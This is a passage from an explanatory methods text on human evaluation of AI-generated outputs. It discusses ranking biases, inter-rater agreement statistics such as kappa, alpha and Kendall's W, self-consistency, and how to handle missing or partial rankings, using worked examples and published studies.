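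The layout of the ranking page could also have affected the results. Trinh and colleagues don't report the order in which the pictures first appeared, and a student who moved nothing would have ranked the leftmost picture best. That would have counted against the tenth attempt if the oldest picture was on the left, and in its favour if the newest was.

A follow-up study could test whether effort was the reason. Because the students were copying a visible target, other people could rank the same pictures without knowing who had made them or in what order. If these raters picked the tenth attempt about as often as the ninth, the students' stronger preference for the tenth probably came from having made it last.

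Researchers can also avoid telling everyone which attempt will be their last. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), participants likewise tried to reproduce a target picture. They had 25 minutes and had to make at least ten attempts, with no maximum.

### Refinement without the user's effort

Choi, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Focus Gen*, had 27 people each judge a series of pictures that they hadn't worked on themselves. The researchers gave an AI agent details of each person's background and visual tastes. The agent generated a picture, criticised it from that person's point of view and rewrote the prompt, for up to five pictures in total. The person then compared the pictures in pairs without knowing the order in which the agent had generated them.

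Across 106 sessions, people preferred one of the refined pictures to the original more often than chance would predict (chi-square 5.20, p < 0.05). The test accounts for a series having more refined pictures than originals. With five pictures, for example, a random choice would be a refined one 80% of the time. The participants hadn't written the prompts and didn't know the order of the pictures, so they couldn't have been favoring their own latest attempt.

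Choi and colleagues also turned the comparisons into scores with TrueSkill, a rating method similar to Elo. People's favourite pictures scored 15.57 on average and the original pictures 7.30. The zero point is arbitrary, as in Elo, so only the difference between the scores is meaningful, although the researchers describe the first as more than double the second.

Even the difference overstates the improvement, because the favourite is whichever picture won the comparisons. If people ranked five equally good pictures at random, the favourite would always place first and the original would place third on average, so the favourite would seem much better even though refinement had achieved nothing. A fairer test would compare the original with the last picture in the series, or with one that somebody else had picked.

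The agent also ranked the pictures on the person's behalf, but its rankings correlated only weakly with the person's own (0.26, not statistically significant). A system that generates several versions and delivers the one its own judge ranks highest will therefore often not deliver the user's favourite.

More attempts also give more chances of a good picture, so the best of ten will usually beat the first even if nobody learns anything along the way. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by comparing a system that repeatedly corrected its picture with one that spent the same number of generation steps on separate pictures and then picked the best. Human raters preferred the corrected pictures 58.7% of the time, so correction seems to help beyond providing extra chances. But an AI model criticized the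 pictures by comparing each one with a detailed written prompt. A person with a vaguer idea might benefit less from the same process, or might benefit more because the pictures help them decide what they want.

### When people stop at different steps

In *Twin Co-Adaptive Dialogue for Progressive Image Generation*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) studied Twin-Co, an image generator that improves its pictures through conversation with the user. Twenty people each completed 30 sessions, working towards a picture they had in mind and recording their satisfaction after every round. Their sense that the system understood their intent peaked around the third round.

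People most often needed four rounds to get a satisfactory result (21.1% of cases). This figure alone doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that most users were satisfied within four rounds, because many of the remaining 78.9% of cases could have needed more.

In another comparison, satisfaction was 70% with two rounds, 85% with four, 87% with six and 88% with eight, while the time rose from 6 minutes to 12. Most of the gain came by the fourth round. People felt best understood around round three, yet they were slightly more satisfied after eight rounds.

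One possible reason is that satisfied users stop. Suppose ten users rate, from 1 to 7, how well a system has understood them. After round three, six give it a 6 and four give it a 3, so the average is 4.8. The six satisfied users stop there, and the other four each give it a 4 after round four. The average has fallen to 4.0 even though nobody lowered their rating.

It is unclear whether this happened with Twin-Co, but it can affect any study in which people decide when to stop. A researcher can carry forward the last rating of everyone who has finished, which would give an average of 5.2 after round four in this example. This assumes the satisfied users would have stayed satisfied if they had continued.

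The same problem affects comparisons between systems. If A satisfies most people within two steps and B takes five, the people still using A at step 5 are those it failed to satisfy earlier, so a comparison at that step would make A look worse than it is. It is better to compare people's final outputs and report separately how many steps they needed.

### Whether a system improves with feedback

Some systems adapt to the user during a session, so a researcher may want to know whether the system itself has improved. In *GUIDE*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that learns a designer's idea of how an app should look. Twelve people with design experience each used it in two sessions. In each session, they received two or three screens from an existing app and created four new ones to match.

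For each new screen, the tool generated eight candidates. The designer picked one and edited it, and the tool used the choice and the edits to adjust its later designs. A scoring model within the tool estimated how well each design fitted the designer's idea. Lee and colleagues measured how often this model scored the designer's pick higher than a candidate the designer had passed over. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. This measure tests the model's predictions rather than the quality of the designs.

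Lee and colleagues tested the model on each new screen, and its accuracy reached 64.7% by the end. But the designers worked on a different screen each time, and the last one might have been easier to predict. The researchers therefore pooled the candidates from rounds two to four and tested each round's version of the model on the whole pool. The final version scored 59.6%. Even this may overstate the model's accuracy, because the pool seems to have included choices the model had already learned from, which should have made the test easier.

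Another version of the model averaged all the screens the designer had approved so far. It improved modestly when Lee and colleagues tested it on each new screen, but it didn't improve on the fixed pool, where it eventually did worse than a model that had learned nothing from the session. Researchers who follow a system over several steps can easily think the system has improved when the tasks have only become easier.

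At the end of each session, Lee and colleagues gave ten new screen descriptions to the original version of the tool and the version the designer had trained. Designers saw the results in pairs, without knowing which version had made each screen, and chose the one that better fitted the app's look. They preferred the trained version in 61.5% of 239 comparisons. Eight of the twelve designers chose it more often than the original, three were evenly split and one preferred the original.

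This design avoids the problem of diverging interactions because both versions answer the same new instructions. It also more directly measures how well outputs match a designer's intent than the picks designers made while they worked. In interviews, some designers said they had considered how much editing a candidate would need. They might pick a screen with the wrong background colour because one change would fix it. The output someone continues with during a session may therefore be the most convenient starting point rather than the closest to their intent.

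## How far raters agree and what agreement shows

A combined ranking doesn't show whether the raters agreed, so researchers also measure *inter-rater agreement*, the extent to which different people rank the same outputs in the same order. High agreement suggests that another group of similar people would produce a similar ranking.

### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of judgments on which two people match. The six colleagues in the dinner study make 15 pairs. Four colleagues preferred A to B, which gives six agreeing pairs, and the other two preferred B to A, which gives one more, so 7 of the 15 pairs agree about A and B. All 15 agree that A is better than D. Across the six comparisons between invitations, there are 61 agreements out of a possible 90, or 67.8%.

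This figure includes luck, because two people who ranked the invitations at random would agree on half the pairs. *Kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is negative when people agree less often than they would by chance. With 67.8% observed agreement and 50% expected by chance, the colleagues' kappa is 0.36, which is also the average Kendall's tau between them. The same conversion gives a kappa of about 0.45 for the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors.

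Versions of kappa differ in how they estimate chance. *Cohen's kappa* is for two fixed raters who sort every item into categories, such as acceptable and unacceptable. If one rater accepts a share a of the items and the other a share b, then

p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

*Fleiss' kappa* is for three or more raters per item. Different people can judge different items, as long as every item has the same number of raters. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is calculated from all the raters' pooled answers. If 60% of all answers are "acceptable" and the other 40% are not, p_e is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52.

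### Krippendorff's alpha

In their basic form, both kappas treat a near miss as a full disagreement. Scores of 5 and 4 for the same output count the same as scores of 5 and 1. *Krippendorff's alpha* can give near misses less weight:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average difference between two people's answers for the same item, and D_e is the average difference between any two answers in the whole data set. The researcher chooses how to measure a difference. A common choice is to square the gap between the two answers, so 5 and 4 differ by 1, and 5 and 1 differ by 16. Alpha also works when some answers are missing.

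In the dinner study, the average squared difference between the ranks two colleagues gave the same invitation is 1.37. Across all pairs of the 24 ranks in the table, it is 2.61. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.37/2.61, or 0.48.

### Kendall's W

*Kendall's W* is for complete rankings by several people. It compares the spread of the systems' rank sums with the largest spread possible, which occurs when everyone gives the same ranking:

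W = 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

As in the Friedman test, there are n people and m systems, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the rank sums and their average. The dinner study's rank sums of 10, 12, 15 and 23 gave an S of 98, so

W = (12 × 98) / (36 × 60) = 0.54.

W runs from 0 to 1, but random rankings don't give 0. They give 1/n on average, which is 0.17 for six people. It is therefore useful to convert W into an average correlation between pairs of people. *Spearman's correlation* between two rankings without ties is

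ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)),

where d is the difference between the two places a system received. P1 and P2 differ only in the order of B and C, so their correlation is 0.8. P4 and P6 have a correlation of −0.2. The average over all 15 pairs of colleagues is (nW − 1)/(n − 1), or 0.45, and for random rankings this average would be around 0.

| Measure | Data it suits | Typical value for random answers |
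|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories or pairwise choices | Depends on the options, 50% for a fair choice between two |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, with the same two raters for every item | 0 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories, with a constant number of raters per item | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ratings or ranks, even with gaps | 0 |
| Kendall's W | Complete rankings of the same systems | 1/n |

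*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI agents, gives much the same guidance on which data suit each kappa and alpha. Caban warns against using Cohen's kappa for large annotation projects, where different people usually judge different items.

### How one bad system can create agreement

Most of the agreement in the dinner study is about D. If the researcher removes D and moves P4's C up to third place, the rank sums for A, B and C are 10, 12 and 14. S is then 8, and

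W = (12 × 8) / (36 × 24) = 0.11.

This is less than the 0.17 that random rankings would give on average. The mean Spearman correlation falls to −0.07 and percent agreement to 46.7%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance, even though none of the colleagues has changed their mind about A, B or C.

The original W of 0.54, like the Friedman result, mainly reflects the colleagues' shared dislike of D. A researcher can check for this by recalculating W with each system left out in turn. W is 0.58 without A or without B and 0.78 without C, but the agreement disappears without D.

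The choice of outputs can have the same effect in real studies. In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (Gan, Mooney and colleagues, 2025), four experienced data visualisation experts compared sets of five AI-generated reports, each a chart with a written interpretation. The researchers chose the five at regular intervals from the lowest to the highest score given by an AI judge. W ranged from 0.51 to 0.65 across six sets. With four people, random rankings would give 0.25 on average, so the mean Spearman correlations between pairs of experts were about 0.35 to 0.53. If the AI judge's scores were at all accurate, each set included some clearly bad and some clearly good reports. The experts would probably have agreed less about five reports of similar quality.

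### How 97.75% agreement can give a kappa of zero

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants apply a user's stored preferences in the right situations. Two people judged whether the user's request was natural and answerable in 400 of its situations. One rejected three and the other rejected six, with no overlap, so they agreed on 391 (97.75%), but kappa was −0.010.

The reason is that two people who accept nearly everything will nearly always agree, even if they choose their few rejections at random. The chance level here is

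0.9925 × 0.985 + 0.0075 × 0.015 = 0.9777.

The observed agreement was slightly below the level expected by chance, so kappa was slightly below zero. If the first person's three rejections had all been among the second person's six, agreement would have risen only to 99.25%, but kappa would have been 0.66.

The same two people also judged whether the remembered preference applied in each situation. They agreed 99.25% of the time, with a kappa of 0.985. The answer was yes in about half the situations, so they would have agreed only 50% of the time by chance. The same percent agreement can therefore give very different kappas, depending on how common each answer is.

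Some researchers use *Gwet's AC1* instead, which estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" answers. This is close to zero when nearly every answer is yes, so AC1 for the 400 requests would be about 0.98. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports both measures for experts who judged whether points in human-written peer reviews were correct. The experts agreed in 84.7% of cases, but kappa was 0.12 and AC1 was 0.81, so reporting only one would make their agreement look either very poor or very good.

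Both numbers are useful because a high AC1 shows that the raters seldom disagreed, while a low kappa shows that they didn't agree on which items were the exceptions. For *PairPref*, the clearest result to report is that the two raters rejected nine requests between them, but never the same one.

When one system nearly always wins, kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, depends on how the researcher records the choices. Suppose two people each prefer system A to system D in 95% of comparisons, and their exceptions coincide no more often than chance predicts. They agree 90.5% of the time. If the researcher records which system each person chose, the chance level is also 90.5%, so kappa is 0. If the researcher shuffles the outputs and records which side of the screen each person chose, the chance level is 50% and kappa is 0.81. A kappa for pairwise choices is hard to interpret unless the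 researcher explains how they recorded the choices.

### Whether studies report agreement at all

For a long time, many studies didn't report how far their raters agreed. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers on image generators. Twenty included judgments by people, and nine of those had people rank several images. None of the 20 reported inter-rater agreement. Only four gave the number of ratings per image, so readers of the other 16 couldn't tell whether more than one person had rated each image.

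Newer surveys suggest that the problem persists. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on AI agents from 2022 to 2026 reported no agreement measure that corrects for chance. Three language models independently classified the same papers, and alpha among their classifications and Caban's was 0.83. The count of 26 in 55 isn't comparable with the earlier result of none in 20, because the field is different and Caban deliberately included a group of papers that used such measures correctly.

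*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers human evaluation of longer AI-written texts. The researchers read 284 papers from language-technology conferences and checked them against 20 reporting criteria, including agreement between raters. Only around half the papers included the raters' guidelines or justified the choice of qualities to rate. Very few reported statistical confidence.

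People can disagree even about what a paper reports. On yes-or-no questions about five papers, the three assistants who helped read them matched the lead researchers' answers 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

### Recent figures for agreement

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, February 2026) contains one of the largest recent measurements of agreement. In each of 5,651 comparisons, three experts from a pool of 16 each chose the better of two AI-written research reports on the same question. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43. All three agreed in 57.8% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. Kappa was higher for law (0.50) and science and technology (0.48) than for daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). Lv and colleagues suggest that reports on law, science and technology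 are easier to verify, while judgments about daily life and the arts are more subjective.

The researchers probably lowered agreement by keeping only the two best reports for each question and not allowing ties, so many choices must have been close. But they probably raised it by training the experts on 20 practice pairs and admitting only those who matched the researchers' own choices at least 80% of the time. They also told the experts in the guidelines to favour relevance if one report was more relevant and the other more complete. The questions came from a program, so there was no user whose intent could settle a disagreement.

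A model that learns from these choices could exceed the 71.4% that Lv and colleagues call a "practical upper bound". The majority's choice can be fairly predictable even when two experts often disagree. With three experts per pair, a model that always picked the majority's choice would match the majority every time and individual experts about 86% of the time.

Raters tend to agree more when the question is narrower. For *NegT2IBench* (2026), 36 people checked whether 600 generated images satisfied each part of a prompt, with three people per image. Fleiss' kappa was 0.72 overall. Raters agreed more on whether an image showed what the prompt asked for (0.73) than on whether it left out what the prompt excluded, as in "no cars" (0.60).

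The number of possible answers matters too. In *KnowVis* (2026), three trained raters scored each generated image from 1 to 5 on qualities such as overall satisfaction. All three gave the same score in 57.0% of cases, about as often as the experts who compared research reports agreed. But alpha was 0.72, far above the experts' kappa of 0.43. Three people choosing at random among five scores would all match only 4% of the time, so a match is much stronger evidence of agreement than it is with fewer possible answers. The researchers rightly calculated alpha before anyone reviewed or corrected the scores, because discussion would have increased it.

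*GENFIG1* (2026) is one of the few recent studies to measure agreement on full rankings. Nine experts looked at the opening sections of 106 scientific papers and ranked six candidate versions of each paper's first figure, with two or three experts per paper and ties allowed. Between experts who ranked the same figures, Kendall's tau was 0.50 and Spearman's correlation was 0.60. Without ties, a tau of 0.50 would mean that two experts put 75% of the pairs of figures in the same order.

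### When most disagreements are about ties

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, November 2026), six people compared 120 pairs of chatbot answers and could call a tie. One person agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves (0.49 against 0.56), and the researchers left that person out. Alpha among the remaining five was 0.47. Removing the person who disagrees most nearly always raises alpha, so 0.47 slightly overstates how well the original six agreed.

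In 63% of disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other picked a side. When both raters picked a side, they agreed much more, with an average kappa of 0.68. This suggests that raters differed more over whether a difference in quality was large enough to mention than over which answer was better.

Casu and colleagues recorded each verdict as a tie or the name of the preferred model. Because there were six models, two verdicts from different comparisons would usually name different ones, which put the chance level of agreement at roughly 15%. But in any one comparison, a person could choose only one of two models or a tie. Two people who guessed, but called ties as often as the annotators did, would agree about 35% of the time. If the five annotators gave the same verdict in 56% of cases, as the published figures suggest, the agreement corrected for chance is about 0.32 using the 35%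 level, instead of 0.47.

The 0.68 needs the same adjustment. The other figures imply that when neither rater called a tie, the two chose the same output about 74% of the time. That is close to the 71.4% for research reports, where ties weren't allowed.

Researchers often describe these numbers with labels such as "moderate", which come from a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977. On that scale, kappas above 0.41 are moderate and those above 0.61 are substantial. Caban objects that the scale has no special authority for evaluating AI, and proposes minimum values of alpha between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on what is at stake. But any fixed minimum is poorly suited to studies of individual intent, because two people who want different invitations should rank them differently.

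### How far people agree with themselves

Raters disagree with each other partly because their own judgments vary over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair used personal information about them and the other didn't. When they judged 75 comparisons again three days later, they favoured the same answer in 68.0% of them.

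People who had first called an answer "much better" chose it again three days later in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). Those who had called it "slightly better" chose it again in 17 of 29 (58.6%). The difference could easily be chance in such a small sample, but it is consistent with people being less consistent when outputs are nearly equal. When people didn't repeat a strong preference, some may have been careless the first time, and others may have changed their minds.

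Self-consistency is a benchmark for agreement between people. Two people who want the same thing and are equally consistent should agree with each other about as often as each repeats their own choices. If people repeat their own choices 70% of the time and agree with others 68% of the time, unsteady judgments could account for nearly all the disagreement. If they repeat their own choices 90% of the time but still agree with others only 68% of the time, they probably differ in what they want or in how they understand the task.

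Figures can be compared only if they come from the same people and outputs. Comparing the 68.0% from this retest with the 71.4% from the research reports would be wrong, because the tasks were different and people in the retest could say that two answers were about the same.

### Why raters disagree

Raters disagree for four main reasons, which affect the *validity* of a ranking differently. A ranking by intent is valid if it shows how well the outputs did what the user wanted.

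| Cause | Signs of it | Effect on validity |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Very fast answers, different answers to repeated items | Small if errors are random, serious if they favour certain outputs |
| Near-equal outputs | Many ties, or low self-consistency on particular pairs | None, as long as nobody reads a firm order into them |
| Different readings of the instruction or the question | People's reasons differ, and agreement rises when the researcher clarifies the task | Serious, because some people judge the wrong thing |
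| Different wishes | People repeat their own answers but differ from each other | None for a person's own ranking, but the combined order may suit few people |

Careless raters can bias results as well as add noise. Otani and colleagues had online workers rate how real a set of images looked, half of them photographs and half generated. The least strictly screened workers took a median of 12 seconds between submissions, and their agreement on realism (alpha) was 0.11. Workers with the platform's top qualification took 25 seconds and had an alpha of 0.53. The less screened workers also rated the generated images at 3.81 out of 5, compared with 2.65, which halved the gap between photographs and generated images from 1.93 points to 0.97. A study with careless raters could therefore make generated images seem much closer to reality than attentive people find them.

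If two outputs follow the intent equally well, raters should split over which is better, and that split is a finding rather than a fault in the study. Training or threatening raters until they agree would be a mistake, because their agreement would then come from an arbitrary rule.

Differing interpretations are a particular risk when raters didn't write the request themselves. If a user asks for "a short invitation", one rater may expect two lines and another half a page. Even when all the raters agree, they can be wrong about which the user meant.

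Raters can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Otani and colleagues asked how well an image matched its description, and alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.26 when they replaced vague answers such as "matches somehow" with more specific ones such as "has several minor discrepancies". *GENFIG1* attributes some of the disagreement among its experts to their priorities, since some cared more about visual design and others about how much information a figure contained. If the question didn't say which of these mattered, both groups answered it properly.

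Clearer guidelines usually increase agreement, but they increase validity only if they match what the user wanted. If a researcher told outside raters to ignore tone in the dinner invitations, the raters would probably agree more, but they would be ignoring what P6 may have cared about most. Caban similarly argues that when people judge conversations with unrealistic simulated users, any agreement between them is agreement about a distorted signal.

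A study of individual intent is supposed to find that people want different things. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), ten people looked at 1,800 scenes and chose from five reasonable actions what they would like a robot to do in each. The researchers explicitly did not treat differences between people as errors. To measure carelessness, they repeated 20 of the scenes without telling anyone and checked how often each person made the same selections. They then gave more weight in the overall results to people whose answers were more consistent.

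Weighting people by self-consistency avoids the main objection to weighting them by agreement with the majority, because a person with unusual but stable wishes keeps their full influence. But someone who always ticks the first box is also perfectly consistent. Shuffling the options before the repeat would reveal such people. The study can't show how much people's wishes differ in general, because the researchers picked the ten participants from a group of 20 for having the most varied questionnaire answers.

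The six rankings in the dinner study aren't enough to tell these causes apart. P6 might have preferred C because they wanted a warm tone, skimmed the invitations, or found C and A nearly equal. If P6 ranked the invitations the same way a week later, carelessness and a near tie would be less likely explanations. A short written reason from P6 would help to distinguish a different wish from a different reading.

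### When everyone judges different outputs

All the measures above require people to judge the same outputs. In *PRISM-X* and the retest of chatbot answers, each person judged answers to their own prompts, so no output had a second rater and agreement about particular outputs can't be calculated.

The researcher can still calculate agreement about *systems*. Suppose each colleague were planning a different party and wrote their own instruction, and the six rankings were the same as before. W would again be 0.54. But P6 might now rank system C first because C happened to write an excellent invitation for P6's party, and P1 might have agreed if P1 had read it.

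A low W in such a study therefore shows only that no system did best for most people, not that the raters were unreliable. A high W is more informative because it means that the systems kept roughly the same order across different people and tasks. Even then, the researcher should check whether a single bad system accounts for the agreement.

Self-consistency can show whether a person's judgments are steady enough to take seriously, and measuring it doesn't require a second rater. *PRISM-X* compared people's rankings with their own ratings minutes later. Repeating the same question after a few days is a stricter test, because people are less likely to remember their first answer. But self-consistency can't reveal an error that someone makes both times, such as favouring the longest output whatever they had asked for.

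A mixed design can recover some of what is missing. Each colleague could rank the outputs for their own party, and all six could then rank the outputs for one instruction they had agreed on. Their agreement on the shared task, along with a few repeated items, would show how much they differ when they judge the same texts. If they agreed closely on that task but ranked the systems differently for their own parties, the most likely explanation would be that different systems suited different tasks.

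## What missing and partial rankings do to the result

The calculations so far have used complete rankings, in which all six colleagues ranked all four dinner invitations. In real studies, participants skip outputs, name only their favourites or leave before the end, and systems sometimes produce nothing to rank. How a researcher should handle a gap in the rankings depends on its cause.

### Why a place is missing

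| Reason for the gap | What the researcher knows about the output |
|---|---|
| The researcher didn't show it to this person | Nothing |
| The researcher asked only for top places | It ranks below the outputs the person named |
| The person tied it with another output | The two are equal, or too close for the person to separate |
| The system failed to answer | Nothing about how good an answer would have been |
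| The person left it out as worthless | It would probably have come at or near the bottom |
| The person stopped early | Nothing, unless the outputs themselves drove the person away |

A ranking is *incomplete* if it leaves out an output that it should include. A ranking of only a person's top two outputs can be complete, because that may be all the researcher wanted.

Papers define "partial" rankings differently. In *Modelling rankings in R*, Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018) call a ranking "partial" if it covers only some of the items or the top places. *A Multiresolution Analysis Framework for the Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Rankings* (2016) uses "partial" for rankings that sort the items into ordered groups, and "incomplete" for rankings of a subset. Readers need to check which kind a study collected, because the two need different calculations.

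### Missing at random and not at random

A place is *missing at random* if, after accounting for everything else the researcher recorded, the reason it is missing is unrelated to the place the output would have received. If a computer crash wipes out P2's ranking, the loss is random. If older participants tire sooner and the researcher knows everyone's age, the older participants who finished can stand in for the older participants who didn't, provided those who finished and those who didn't have similar opinions.

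A place is *missing not at random* if whether it is missing depends on what the place would have been, as when a colleague leaves out invitation C because it is hopeless. In the data, this gap looks the same as one caused by a crash, so the researcher has to find the reason another way, usually by asking.

Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, point out that most methods for combining rankings ignore why items are missing or silently assume that the reason doesn't matter. In their extreme example, an item is removed from every ranking except those in which it came last. The item then looks terrible, however many people had put it first.

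### Two people name only their top two

Suppose P5 and P6 rank only their top two invitations. P5 ranks B first and C second, and P6 ranks C first and A second. The researcher could drop both people, average only the places that people gave, or fill the gaps. Places 3 and 4 are left over in each ranking, so a neutral way to fill the gaps is to give both unranked invitations the average of those places, 3.5.

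| Treatment | A | B | C | D | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.83 | 0.33 |
| Drop P5 and P6 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| Average only the places given | 1.40 | 1.80 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 0.40 |
| Give unranked invitations 3.5 | 1.75 | 2.08 | 2.50 | 3.67 | 0.33 |

Dropping P5 and P6 more than doubles A's lead. They were the only colleagues who preferred C to A, so C also falls half a place. Kendall's W rises from 0.54 to 0.73, which overstates how much the group agreed. Yet both people had made clear which of A and B they preferred, since each named only one of the two.

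Filling the gaps with 3.5 keeps A's lead at 0.33, partly by luck. A and B had each come third in one of the two shortened rankings, so each total rises by half a place. If only P6 had given a shortened ranking, A's lead would have been 0.42.

The researcher can also check every way the two people could have finished their rankings. P5 could have put A third or fourth, and P6 could have put B third or fourth. Across these possibilities, A's lead ranges from 0.17 to 0.50, so A stays ahead in every case.

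### Three people leave out the same invitation

Now suppose P5 and P6 give full rankings, but P1, P3 and P4 leave out C because they would never send it. C keeps only its places from P2, P5 and P6, which are 2, 2 and 1. Their average is 1.67, which ties C with A, although C was third in the full data. C rises because the average excludes the half of the group that rejected it.

Comparing the items in pairs doesn't correct for the missing rankings. Among the three colleagues who ranked C, it beats A by two to one, B by two to one and D by three to none. A researcher who looked only at these majorities would pick C as the winner, although four of the six colleagues prefer A to C.

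The gaps also distort agreement. With complete rankings, Kendall's tau between P1 and P6 is 0.33. They disagree only about whether C is better than A and B, so when P1 leaves out C, they rank the remaining items in the same order and tau rises to 1.

If the researcher knows that the three people found C worthless, they can reasonably put it last in those people's rankings. C's mean rank is then 2.83 and D's is 3.50, which restores the order A, B, C, D. But if C failed to load on three screens, last place would penalize it unfairly. Without knowing why C went unranked, the researcher can say only that its mean rank would have been between 1.33 and 2.83, a range too wide to determine whether it won.

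### How Plackett–Luce uses a partial ranking

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, so it can use the choices a person made without guessing the rest. With worths of 4, 2, 1 and 1 for the four systems, the answer "A, then B" has the probability

4/8 × 2/4 = 0.25.

This is also the sum of the probabilities of ABCD and ABDC (0.125 each), the two full rankings consistent with the answer.

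But if the person saw only A and B, the same answer has a probability of 4/6, or 0.67, because C and D were never available. Turner and colleagues found that software for the model usually handled either top places or subsets, but not both. Their own package accepted only subsets at the time. If a researcher enters P5's "B, C" into a program that accepts only subsets, the program treats A and D as items P5 never saw and ignores P5's preference for B over A. If the researcher enters P6's answer the same way, A beats B by three people to one, the same result as dropping P5 and P6.

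The model also depends on assumptions about why places are missing. When people name only their top places, the assumptions are that every unnamed output ranks below every named one, and that the number of places a person gives doesn't depend on how they would have ordered the rest. When people rank only a subset of the outputs, the assumption is that whether an output has a place doesn't depend on how the person would have ranked it.

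The second assumption fails because three people left C out of their rankings. Fitting a Plackett–Luce model to the remaining ranks gives C a 53% chance of coming first, A 31% and B 15%. This result is worse than that of the mean rank, which tied A and C.

D's chance in that fit is zero because, without P4's place for C, D comes last in every ranking. When gaps leave few comparisons, a system can easily win or lose all of them, which makes its estimated worth extreme. Turner and colleagues prevent this by adding artificial comparisons with an imaginary item, which keeps the estimates finite and pulls them slightly closer together.

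### When the order survives

Missing comparisons do less harm if they depend on places in the ranking rather than on particular outputs. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues give an example with three items, with worths of 14, 5 and 1, and keep only the comparison between each person's first and second choices. The strongest item should beat the middle one 74% of the time, and it wins 71% of their remaining comparisons. The middle item should beat the weakest 83% of the time, but it wins only 56% of their remaining comparisons, because the two are compared only when the strongest item comes last. The order is still right, but the middle item now looks only slightly better than the weakest.

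They prove that this always holds for pairs if people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and the same rule about places applies to everyone. With enough data, a researcher can then recover the true order, but not how far apart the items are.

Real opinions needn't follow the model. In another of their examples, 80% of people rank three items XYZ, 10% rank them YZX and 10% rank them ZYX. If the study keeps only second and third places, X appears only in the rankings that put it last, so it loses every comparison even though 80% of people rank it first.

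Grishina and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry rankings of recommendation algorithms were much more stable than averaged scores when some results were missing. That is a good reason to use the model for incomplete results, but the study used datasets in place of human raters. People may leave out an output because they dislike it, so the rankings may not be as stable in a study with human participants.

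### Leaving outputs out on purpose

Ranking twenty long reports is tedious, so a researcher may give each participant only some of them. *Conover's F Test as an Alternative to Durbin's Test* (Best and Rayner, 2014) discusses a common way to do this, the *balanced incomplete block design*. Every participant ranks the same number of items, every item appears equally often, and every pair of items appears together equally often.

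Four colleagues could each rank three of the four dinner invitations, in the sets ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. Three colleagues would then rank each invitation, and two would compare each pair. Without this balance, an invitation that appeared mostly beside weak ones would get a better mean rank than it deserved.

Researchers should assign the sets at random, so that which set a person sees doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues tested random selection on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, keeping one comparison per person, between the kinds at two places in that person's ranking. The results were closer to those from the full data when they chose the two places at random for each person than when they used the same two places for everyone.

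The *Durbin test* does for these designs what the Friedman test does for complete rankings. With m systems, k of them in each person's set and r people ranking each system, the statistic is

12(m − 1) / (r × m × (k² − 1)) × S,

where S is again the sum of the squared distances between the systems' rank totals and their average. If everyone ranks everything, k equals m, r equals the number of people, and the formula becomes Friedman's.

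NIST's *Durbin Test*, a reference page from the US standards institute, has an example that amounts to seven people each ranking three of seven systems. Each system is ranked three times, so its ranks would add up to 6 on average if the rankings were random. The actual totals run from 3 to 9, and their squared differences from 6 add up to 28 (S), which gives a test statistic of 12. On a chi-square distribution with 6 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.06, just short of significance.

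NIST prefers a second version of the test, which compares a corrected statistic with an F distribution. This version gives a p-value of about 0.005 for the same data. Best and Rayner also found that the F version was generally better at detecting real differences.

Neither figure is accurate for a study this small. The seven rankings in the example fit a single order of the systems perfectly, so no result could be more extreme. Seven people who each ranked three items at random could produce 279,936 sets of rankings, and 5,040 of those would fit some single order, so the exact p-value is 0.018. With so few people, counting the possibilities by computer is safer than relying on either approximation.

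### When a system fails to answer

*HARMONY* left out scenes on which any method had failed. *PRISM-X* kept its failures, and shows how much the treatment can matter.

About 6.7% of the conversations in that experiment had errors, mostly because no computing hardware was free. The first reply failed in 3.2% of conversations, and the error came later in 3.5%. Participants still had to rank and rate all four models, so even a model that returned only an error message received a rank. That rank doesn't show how well the model would have replied.

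A failed first reply lowered a model's score by about 55 points out of 100 and left it almost no chance of ranking first. Later errors lowered the score by about 8 points and had no clear effect on how often a model ranked first. The model trained on everyone's pooled judgments had more hardware errors than the others, which put it at a disadvantage against the individually adapted model. Kirk and colleagues tried six ways of handling these errors.

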